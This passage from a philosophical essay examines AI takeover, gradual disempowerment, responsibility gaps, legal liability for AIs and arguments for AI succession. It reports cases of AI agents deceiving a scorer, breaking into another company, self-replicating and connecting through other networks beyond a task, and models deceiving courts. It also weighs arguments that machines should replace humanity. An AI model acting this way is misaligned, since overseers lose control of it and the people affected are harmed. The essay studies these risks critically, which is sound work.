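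Sparrow writes about the machine's whims and what it might want. A machine without a will presumably has no whims or wants, but his argument may not need them. Suppose two towns hold open-air concerts. In one, the governor could ban the concerts but happens to like music. In the other, a machine could cut off the electricity but doesn't, because the concerts slightly raise its score. The first town will lose its concerts if the governor goes deaf, and the second if electricity becomes more expensive. Neither town could prevent this, and both have reason to be careful in the meantime.

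The power to interfere isn't enough, however, since heavy rain could also stop a concert. Unlike rain, the machine selects actions for their results. If the town bought a generator to escape its control, the machine might find another way to stop the music. So Sparrow's argument requires the machine to have thin agency as well as power, but not consciousness or intentions of its own.

Luck's main objection is that the argument would also apply to God. A perfectly good and all-powerful God could interfere in any of our choices, and we couldn't remove God from power. Sparrow's argument therefore implies that we should hope God doesn't exist, so anyone who hopes otherwise has to reject one of its premises. Luck adds that Pettit once wondered whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain a state that dominated nobody.

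Some republicans would accept the conclusion about God. The comparison is also weaker in practice than in theory, because God is good by definition, while a machine's friendliness would come from training, and people would have to check it.

Luck makes better use of the comparison in answering Sparrow's other suspicion, that a machine with built-in limits on what it could want might not be an agent. Believers consider God an agent even though God can't want to do wrong. Similarly, you are presumably incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and you are still an agent.

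Whether or not such a machine counts as an agent, built-in limits might protect people's freedom by Pettit's standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that powerful people don't reduce their domination by restraining themselves. An outside check has to remove their option to interfere, or something internal has to disable them, as a deep-seated neurosis might. A machine that could cut off a city's electricity would therefore dominate the city even if it always chose not to. Circuit breakers that responded only to human hands would prevent this. Republicans therefore have reason to care more about what a machine can do than about how kind it is, even if it has no inner life.

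A machine without thick agency would still differ from a human tyrant, because it wouldn't despise anybody. The political theorist Melvin Rogers emphasises that black American republicans such as David Walker objected to white Americans' unchecked power and also to how white Americans regarded them. Rogers argues that legal checks were necessary but could not by themselves repair the systematic denial of black people's worth. People ruled by a machine would not have to overcome contempt in the machine itself, though it might treat some of them just as badly if it had learned from people who felt contempt.

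### Control without a controller

People under Sparrow's superintelligence would know what was in charge. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control without any machine seeking it. It argues that economies and states have served people's interests partly because they needed people to take part. A government that relies on taxes from its citizens' wages, and on soldiers who might refuse to fire, has to keep both groups reasonably content. If machines did most of the work and guarded the state, the government would have less reason to keep people content, even if every machine did exactly what its owner asked.

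Competition could push people into this position even if few of them wanted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reading of Karl Marx on which market forces dominate people. Whatever a producer thinks is worth making, she has to make what is most profitable or her competitors will drive her out of business. A firm that wanted to keep its human staff could face the same pressure if its rivals were replacing theirs. Pettit wouldn't call this domination, since nobody is the firm's master, but philosophers such as Dorothea Gädeke and Rafeeq Hasan think that social structures can dominate people in their own right. Either way, there is no ruler to depose, so people can escape only by changing rules that everyone follows, including the people who now benefit from them.

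People could also lose control because machines are helpful. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, question the common view that an AI is safe if it does what people intend, since the AI can influence those intentions. If its task is to satisfy people's preferences, the easiest way may be to change them. They define a loss of human agency as a loss of people's power to control their own social, political and economic goals, now and in the future.

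Suppose a student asks an app each week what she should study. By chance she gets good marks on her first two chemistry tests, so the app recommends chemistry a little more often. She improves with practice and starts to enjoy it, which makes chemistry an even better recommendation. After a year she no longer considers history, a subject she might have loved. The app never lied to her or pressured her, and she would say she chose freely. A teacher could have had the same effect, but one app may be advising millions of students.

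Mitelut and colleagues simulated simple interactions between people and AI systems that were truthful and never coercive. Biases that arose by chance could still grow and reduce the simulated people's agency. Systems that could affect people's values eventually changed those values drastically, even with only a tenth or a hundredth as much influence as other factors. A weak influence could therefore add up if it kept pushing in one direction. The simulation is not good evidence of how much real people would change, since they also argue with friends, get bored and sometimes do the opposite of what an app suggests.

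Their remedy is to measure a system's effects on human agency separately from how well it satisfies people's wishes, and to penalise it for reducing agency. They think AI systems would increasingly have to do the measuring, because people may feel in control when they aren't. But then a machine would decide how much freedom people needed, which is uncomfortably close to Sparrow's benevolent dictator. They also suggest a fixed limit on how far AI systems may influence people's values. That is more like the outside check Pettit asks for, if people set the limit and can enforce it.

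The student's position is different from the ministry's. She can delete the app whenever she likes, so it doesn't control her. But it has made her less likely to resist, because she sees nothing to resist.

### Who is responsible?

We usually hold people responsible for what a machine does if they could predict and control it. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap, because their makers and operators can't always predict or control what the machines will do. If a machine lacks thick agency and so can't be responsible either, it seems that nobody is.

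The gap is real but often narrower than it looks. The phone company couldn't have predicted that its system would learn to promise refunds that never arrived, but it could have predicted that a system trained on customers' ratings might learn to please callers in ways the company wouldn't want, and it could have tested for this. So somebody may be to blame for taking that risk, even though nobody decided to deceive customers. When even careful developers couldn't have foreseen the harm, courts and lawmakers still have to decide who should bear the loss. They can make a company pay without finding it at fault, as they often do with the owners of dangerous animals.

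In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin start from the premise that machines lack intentions. Many legal rules depend on what someone intended. Fraud, for example, usually requires an intention to deceive, so a company might escape liability if its chatbot misled customers and no employee had meant it to. Ayres and Balkin recommend holding the people who design and deploy AI systems to objective standards instead, which compare what they did with what a reasonable person would have done. Like Samuel's claim that a machine's intentions are really the programmer's, this approach rightly looks to the people behind the machine, but it doesn't assume that the programmer had those intentions.

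In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) think that holding people liable is necessary but not enough. In their example, somebody lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. It makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' models and services. Three months later FBI agents arrive, because the home network has been connecting through nearby ones, including a defence contractor's. Some of the programs no longer exist, and nobody will admit to running the one that approved the connection. A court would have to find out which AI did it, and on whose behalf, before it could blame anyone.

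Even if the court identified the owner, she might have taken every reasonable precaution. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a killing spree. The law might hold Wal-Mart liable for hiring him carelessly, but it also punishes the employee, who knew what he was planning and could easily have stopped himself. They want the law to be able to penalise AI systems directly, because an owner who had to check every decision would lose the benefit of delegating. If a penalty set back an AI's goals by more than the offence advanced them, a competent AI would avoid the offence.

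Arbel and colleagues use words like "want" in a purely behaviourist sense, which amounts to thin agency. They don't claim that an AI would fear punishment or suffer from it. If they are right, threats can work on a machine that lacks thick agency because it pursues goals and adapts when the consequences of its actions change.

One proposal is a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which people would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An AI would need the company's digital certificate to act on its behalf, so the AI's actions could be traced to the human owners. AIs need money and computing power for almost any goal, so a court that could confiscate them would have some influence over the AIs. Writers on AI risk usually cite the same need as a reason machines might seek power.

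Courts would also have to penalise the right AI. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either does something wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both twins are satisfied so long as either gets what she wants, a court has to punish both. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack gave up their own chances for the sake of the group, so penalising one of them would probably have done little to deter the rest. Arbel and colleagues predict that a market of A-corps, which doesn't exist yet, would solve this problem in time, because AI managers would share control only with AIs that had the same goals, and badly organised companies would run out of money.

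The attack also suggests a more serious difficulty. The agents responded to an incentive, but they did so by breaking into another company to learn how to fool the scorer they expected. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour as legal penalties change. This supports their claim that penalties affect what models do, but in a real case a model might find it easier to deceive the court than to obey the law. They expect some AIs to present false credentials, and propose severe penalties for that too.

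### When no court can enforce the law

All these remedies require a court that can take something away from the offender. If the offender runs the payment system, the court must rely on the offender to carry out an order to freeze its account. Arbel and colleagues address the related worry that an AI might behave well only until it was strong enough to stop. They reply that A-corps would acquire their resources where legal authorities could see and confiscate them, and that A-corps that profited from trade would have reason to help defend the legal order if another A-corp turned against it. These safeguards might help a court keep its power, but not regain it.

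Liability is a weak deterrent against the worst disasters even while the courts still work. Suppose a firm worth £10 billion is considering a project with a 1 per cent chance of causing £10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is £100 billion, but the firm can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected liability is at most £100 million. If the project would earn it £200 million, the firm has a financial reason to go ahead. If the disaster is a machine taking control, there may also be nobody left who can sue.

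Laws against such disasters have to take effect before they happen, for example by punishing near misses or requiring a licence before anyone connects a system to the grid. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require AIs to act through registered A-corps when their actions affect the public. Rules like these would have helped the ministry before it handed over its last power station. Afterwards, the officials who signed the papers would be just as responsible as before, but nobody could hold them to account.

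### Bargaining with machines

People who can't force a machine to do something may still be able to bargain with it. Salib and Goldstein argue in an earlier paper, *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), that without certain legal rights for AIs, people and capable AIs with different goals might each have reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein would let AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages, which could make peace rational for both sides because both could profit from trade.

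Suppose that in each round two sides can trade peacefully or attack. If both trade, each gets 3, and if both attack, each gets 1. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. When there is only one round, attacking is better whatever the other side does. But suppose there is always a probability *p* of another round, and that after any attack both sides get 1 in every later round. If the other side trades until it is attacked, trading is worth 3/(1 − *p*) in total and attacking is worth 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Trading is worth more if *p* is greater than 1/2.

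A machine needs only thin preferences to bargain. It has to rank outcomes, compare plans and roughly predict what the other side will do, but it doesn't have to enjoy what it gets. For example, a system that calculated digits of pi might sell some of its computing time to pay for electricity. A system that was only a collection of reflexes couldn't bargain, because no offer would change what it did.

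The calculation also assumes that neither side can win outright. If a successful attack gave the machine 5 in every round from then on, attacking would be worth 5/(1 − *p*), which is more than trading is worth however likely another round is. So bargaining could help prevent a takeover while each side can still hurt the other, but it offers little once the machine can win outright. The machine would face a similar risk, because people who had granted it rights only for their own safety might withdraw them as soon as they felt safe.

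In *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan (2022) gives a moral reason for recognising AIs' rights. He starts from the dangers of machines that follow moral rules without understanding them as we do. For example, in the film *I, Robot*, a computer that has to protect humans from harm concludes that it should enslave them for their own good. One alternative is to build machines with a human-like moral psychology. Arvan thinks such machines would plausibly be conscious, with interests and wills of their own, and therefore entitled to much the same rights as people. The control problem would then be to ensure that neither side had unjust control over the other.

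An off switch is a sensible precaution for an ordinary machine, but if the machine is a person, whoever holds the switch can kill someone at will. Arvan expects people to abuse this power, as they have abused power over one another. Engineers could program the machines not to object, but he thinks this would make them "thought-slaves". Leaving out the switch would also be dangerous, because machines with a human-like psychology would probably share our selfishness and might be much more capable than we are.

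Arvan borrows from David Hume and John Rawls the idea that justice is realistic only when people have roughly similar needs and roughly similar powers, so that nobody can dominate everyone else. Human dictators tend to fall eventually because none of them is vastly more capable than the people they rule, but a machine might be. Engineers could limit the machines' intelligence, but Arvan objects that this may be unjust to the machines. People could try to enhance themselves to keep up, but he objects that this could start an arms race. He doesn't claim to have a solution.

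This problem depends on the assumption that a human-like moral psychology would make a machine a person. People who believe that humans and machines differ in kind can reject that assumption and keep the off switch with a clear conscience. This practical benefit of the difference lasts only while people still have the switch. If they are wrong, they are dominating persons even if they never use the switch. They could avoid some of this risk by not giving human-like machines any job that requires an off switch. Running a power grid, for example, doesn't obviously require a human moral psychology.

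## Would it matter to the value of the future what kind of thing had won?

If machines took over the world from people, there would be somebody left to enjoy it only if the machines were conscious. Whether a takeover by conscious machines would be better or worse than one by unconscious machines depends on what makes a future good, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Three futures

Here are three ways the world might be in a thousand years. In the first, people still run it and live rather better than we do. In the second, machines have replaced people and lead conscious lives richer than any human life so far. In the third, machines have replaced people and do everything they do in the second, but none of them is conscious. To keep the comparison simple, the replacement is assumed to be peaceful in both machine futures. People gradually stopped having children, and the last of them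 died of old age.

Hedonists think that only experience makes a life good or bad. They would rank the conscious machines' future first, then the human one, and give the unconscious machines' future a value of zero. But if the conscious machines were miserable, their future would be worse than the unconscious machines' future. The philosopher David Benatar, who thinks that coming into existence is always a harm, would prefer the unconscious machines' future to a human one.

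Others think people's lives go well when they get what they want, so their ranking of the futures depends on what counts as wanting. Häggström's chess program has a z-desire to double its rooks, and it often does so. If z-desires count, the third future is as good as the second, because the machines in both bring about the same things. But we could then easily make an excellent future by building billions of thermostats and setting each to the temperature its room already has. Most people would take that as a reason to count only the desires of conscious beings, in which case the third future again has zero value. On this view, the human future may gain some value because most people alive today want humanity to continue after their deaths.

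Some philosophers also count achievements and relationships, whether or not anyone enjoys them. Unconscious machines might correctly prove the Riemann hypothesis, but it is unclear whether this would be an achievement if an achievement requires someone who understands what they did. Two such machines could also exchange favours for centuries, but they would hardly be friends if neither cared about the other. So the third future would score a little above zero at best.

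On this view, the choice between the first two futures depends partly on continuity, because machines that carried on human art and science would preserve more of what is valuable than machines that started afresh. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that making such beings could give our lives more meaning. One of his reasons is that human-like lives would continue after we die, which he calls a collective afterlife.

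The philosopher Jan Narveson thinks we should make people happy but have no duty to create more happy people. On a view like his, which counts only effects on particular people, the three futures are equally good. The replacement harmed nobody who was alive, and the humans who would otherwise have been born never existed, so they missed nothing. But by the standards of Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

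A real takeover might not be peaceful, and killing or subjugating the people now alive is a serious wrong on most views, whatever follows. Murdering a family so that a happier one can have their house is still murder, however happy the new family is. People who judge outcomes only by adding up experiences have the most trouble explaining this, because a large enough gain could in principle outweigh the deaths. But even Benatar, who would like humanity to end, accepts extinction only if people choose it by not having children.

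### A rich society with nobody in it

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes how something like the third future could come about without any machine seizing power. Suppose people can copy their minds into computers, which Bostrom calls uploading, and later learn to split minds into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. An uploaded worker might stop doing her own accounts because she can rent an arithmetic module more cheaply. She might then hire a language module to put her thoughts into words, and an executive module to manage her life according to her goals. Anyone who insisted on doing these things herself would be like someone who knits her own cardigans, and would lose business to those who used modules. Eventually there might be no whole minds left, only modules trading with one another.

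Bostrom thinks that most of us would value these arrangements for their own sake only if they could have conscious experiences. We already treat companies this way, and close them without pity when they no longer serve anyone's welfare. A society made up entirely of arrangements without conscious experience could be far richer and cleverer than ours and still be, in his word, "uninhabited". He later called it a Disneyland with no children. He thinks it would be a catastrophe if machines replaced biological humans and none of the machines were conscious, but he doesn't object to the replacement itself, because he sees no fundamental moral difference between a mind that runs on neurons and one that runs on silicon.

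Economic statistics would not show this catastrophe, since output could be higher than ever. But calling it a catastrophe assumes that only conscious beings have welfare, and anyone who thinks z-desires count toward welfare would deny this.

Bostrom argues that we have no strong reason to expect consciousness to survive competition, though he doesn't claim that competition will eliminate it. One hope is that music, jokes and dancing would survive as signals, like a peacock's tail, which only a healthy bird can grow. Bostrom replies that future workers could instead pay auditors to inspect their abilities directly. His remedy is a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top that could steer competition away from such outcomes. This would replace one danger with another, because a power strong enough to do that would be very hard to contest.

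In another of Bostrom's scenarios, the workers stay conscious but spend all their time on drab work, improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. A hedonist might think this worse than the uninhabited society. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading guide to Bostrom's later book, quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who compares people who recoil from a future of uploaded minds to parents who disown their children for betraying the parents' values. The comparison is fair for conscious workers, who might think their lives worth living even if we wouldn't want to live them, but it doesn't apply to the uninhabited society, where nobody is conscious.

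### Should people step aside?

A few writers think humanity ought to bring about the second future deliberately. In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, Derek Shiller (2017) starts from the widely accepted principle that it would be wrong to keep warming the planet for a small gain to ourselves if this did much greater harm to future generations. This holds even though our policies affect who will be born, so the people who suffer would owe their existence to our choice. Shiller can't find a good reason to accept this but deny that we should make the future much better when we would sacrifice comparatively little, since both cases involve choosing between a better-off population and a different, worse-off one.

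He then assumes that engineers will be able to build minds with every morally relevant quality, including consciousness, and without human failings such as cruelty and bodily decay. These beings would live better lives than people do, and the land and energy that people need could support them more efficiently. He concludes that the decent thing would be for our species to die out and leave them the resources. He rules out force. Each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last people would have their artificial offspring for company.

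One objection is that our imperfections give our lives depth. Shiller replies that designers could build in any imperfections worth having, and that evolution is unlikely to have given us exactly the right ones. We don't teach our children to be bad with money to make them value financial security more. Another objection is that we could improve people instead. He answers that it would probably be easier to start from scratch, and that improved people would still need food and space.

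Both replies are good if we grant Shiller's assumptions, but he underestimates the loss. For many people, a world without grandchildren would be one of the greatest losses they could imagine. Shiller also doesn't claim that anyone should be barred from having children, and if enough families go on having them, humanity won't die out. He allows that small human communities could remain for the sake of diversity. His thesis then becomes a much less startling claim about how to divide the planet's resources.

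Shiller asks readers who reject his conclusion which assumption they would give up. He calls it very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether a machine was conscious, and someone who thinks humans and machines differ in kind will probably object on this ground. He warns that relying on this doubt is precarious for anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant, since a better theory of the mind might remove the doubt.

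Dan Faggella, a market researcher who studies AI, organises events about the "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace humanity. At one in New York in September 2025, described in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), he told the audience that consciousness might be the most precious thing in the universe, a flame for which humanity is only the current torch. He suggested that if AI could carry the flame much further, we should let it. But if the machines weren't conscious, replacing humanity with them would put the flame out. A researcher from an AI company told the journalist Sigal Samuel that he could accept human extinction because AI systems have learned from human text, so the human spirit would live on in them. But preserving human text isn't enough to make something an acceptable replacement for people, since libraries do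 that too.

Sigal Samuel objects that value is always value to someone, and that we are valuable to ourselves. But the lives of conscious machines would presumably be valuable to those machines too. Her reply works better as a defence of favouring our own species. A family needn't give up its home to strangers who would enjoy it more, and humanity might be entitled to continue even if its successors would have better lives. Shiller would call this a bias like favouring one's own race. Much of the disagreement is about whether belonging to a species is more like belonging to a race or to a family.

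Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, relies more on inevitability. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that humanity has no united way to stop AI, that researchers will come to understand intelligence, that they will then build superintelligence, and that the most intelligent systems will gain power over time. In *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, he says that if AI is the inevitable next step in the development of the universe, we should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". But inevitability alone is not a reason to embrace something, since our own deaths are inevitable and most of us don't want to hasten them. His four steps also concern intelligence, not consciousness, so they could just as easily lead to the third future as to the second.

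According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton also thinks it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and that we might regard them as citizens in some contexts. That may be right if they have interests. But citizens share a country with the people already living there, so this is an argument for coexistence rather than succession.

Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label hides a larger group, who reject AI successionism but still want "posthumans" to replace our species. Posthumans would be transformed versions of us, merged with machines or uploaded to them. Elon Musk's position is harder to classify. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, quotes a post in which he called spreading superintelligence to the stars a great success for a "biological bootloader". A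 bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. Whether machines can be conscious also matters personally to anyone who plans to upload, because if uploads aren't conscious, the third future could be full of copies of people who thought they would survive.

One can welcome artificial heirs without wanting them to replace us. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should prevent their extinction. But if climate change or an incurable virus brought humanity close to extinction, they think an artificial successor might preserve that value and pass it on. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggested on Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, that the worthy successor might be a wiser civilisation that used AI as a set of tools.

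### A sum with an unknown in it

Nobody can reliably tell whether a machine is conscious, so anyone who compares a human future with a machine one has to allow for uncertainty. Suppose the human future has a value of 100, and the machine future has a value of 300 if its inhabitants are conscious and 0 if they are not. If the probability that they are conscious is *p*, the machine future has an expected value of 300*p*, which is greater than 100 when *p* is more than 1/3.

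Conscious machines might also suffer. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that conscious machines would have lives bad enough to give their future a value of −300. The average value of a conscious machine future falls to 0.75 × 300 − 0.25 × 300 = 150. The expected value of a machine future is then 150*p*, so *p* has to be more than 2/3 for it to exceed the value of a human future.

| Probability that the machines are conscious | Expected value if conscious lives would be good | Expected value with a one-in-four risk of bad lives |
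|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 | 30 |
| 50% | 150 | 75 |
| 80% | 240 | 120 |

The human future is better on both assumptions at 20 per cent, and the machine future is better on both at 80 per cent. At 50 per cent, the ranking depends on how likely the machines are to suffer.

A successionist could say that 300 is far too low, since machines might spread across the galaxy. If we make it 100,000 and ignore suffering, the machine future comes out better whenever *p* is more than one in a thousand. The argument now resembles Blaise Pascal's wager, in which even a small chance of an infinite reward is supposed to be reason enough to believe in God. But people who kept control might also spread across the galaxy, or create happy machines themselves, so the human future should get the large number too.

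People who keep control can also change their minds. Handing over to unconscious machines might be impossible to reverse, and nobody would be left to regret it. Suppose *p* is 1/2, conscious machines would have good lives, and research will eventually show whether the machines are conscious. Handing over now has an expected value of 150. Waiting, and handing over only if the machines turn out to be conscious, has an expected value of 0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 100 = 200. So even someone who accepts every number in the example should wait, unless the delay reduces the expected value by more than 50.

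The sum leaves out how the machines came to power. If they killed everyone, we could subtract something for the deaths, but that would imply that a good enough future could make up for murder. The sum also leaves out whether anyone agreed to machine rule. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes someone at a large AI company who saw no alternative to rule by an AI that he hoped would be benevolent. She objects that such visions leave little room for human self-determination, and changing the value of *p* would not address that objection. We also have no common unit for comparing a human life with that of a very different mind, so the figure of 300 is close to a guess. And giving an unconscious future a value of zero rejects the view that a correct proof is worth something even if nobody is there to read it.

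Calculations like this could also mislead engineers who think a takeover is likely into thinking they should make the machine conscious, so that somebody benefits when it wins. A conscious machine might suffer, and people might hesitate to switch it off while they still could. Making it conscious would be a sensible precaution only if people had almost no chance of stopping it and good reason to think it would enjoy the result.

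### The thinking reed

Losing control of the future need not make people worth any less. Pascal wrote in his *Pensées*, published after he died in 1662, that a human being is only a reed, the weakest thing in nature, but a thinking reed. A drop of water can kill him. But even if the universe crushed him, Pascal argued, he would still be nobler than what killed him, because he knows that he is dying and that the universe has the advantage over him, while the universe knows nothing of this.

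An unconscious machine is only partly like Pascal's universe. A drop of water contains no information about the person it kills, but a machine in control may keep a record of its own power. We can say that the machine still knows nothing about its power only if we accept Searle's view of what counts as understanding. If the machine were conscious, it might know as much about its victory as the people it defeated, and Pascal's contrast would disappear. His consolation therefore depends on the difference between humans and machines, while most predictions about a takeover do not.

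Kant's account of dignity applies whether or not the winner is ignorant. He distinguished things that have a price, which we can replace with something of equal value, from persons, who have dignity and so have no equivalent. He thought people have dignity because they can recognise reasons and govern themselves by them. A prisoner of war can still do that, and so could people living under a machine. This also answers Shiller, because on Kant's view a being with a better life can't make up for the loss of a person.

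But a machine that really responded to reasons would have this kind of dignity too. Newborns can't assess reasons, yet hardly anyone concludes that they lack dignity, so dignity can't depend on that capacity alone. Perhaps we should also include sentience, as Lavazza and Vilaça do when they describe what gives humans their value.

The pessimist can answer that none of this comforts anyone who has lost everything. Dignity doesn't give the people in the town anything to drink when the factory takes all the water. Pascal's reed has its advantage only until it dies, so if everyone is dead, nobody is left to be noble. A machine might also do something worse than crush people by shaping what they want and what they think to question, as the app did with the student. That could gradually weaken the capacity that Kant thought gave them dignity.

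The pessimist is right about comfort, and the point about shaping people is serious for anyone who bases dignity on a capacity that others can damage. But a claim about dignity can be true and important without being comforting. An innocent prisoner may get no comfort from his innocence, yet it is the reason his sentence is unjust. Similarly, people's standing explains why a takeover would wrong them, even if the new owners made better use of the planet. Survivors who understood this would have no reason to think the machine deserved to rule them because it was cleverer. People who still have control can use the same point against anyone who says a more intelligent successor is entitled to their place.
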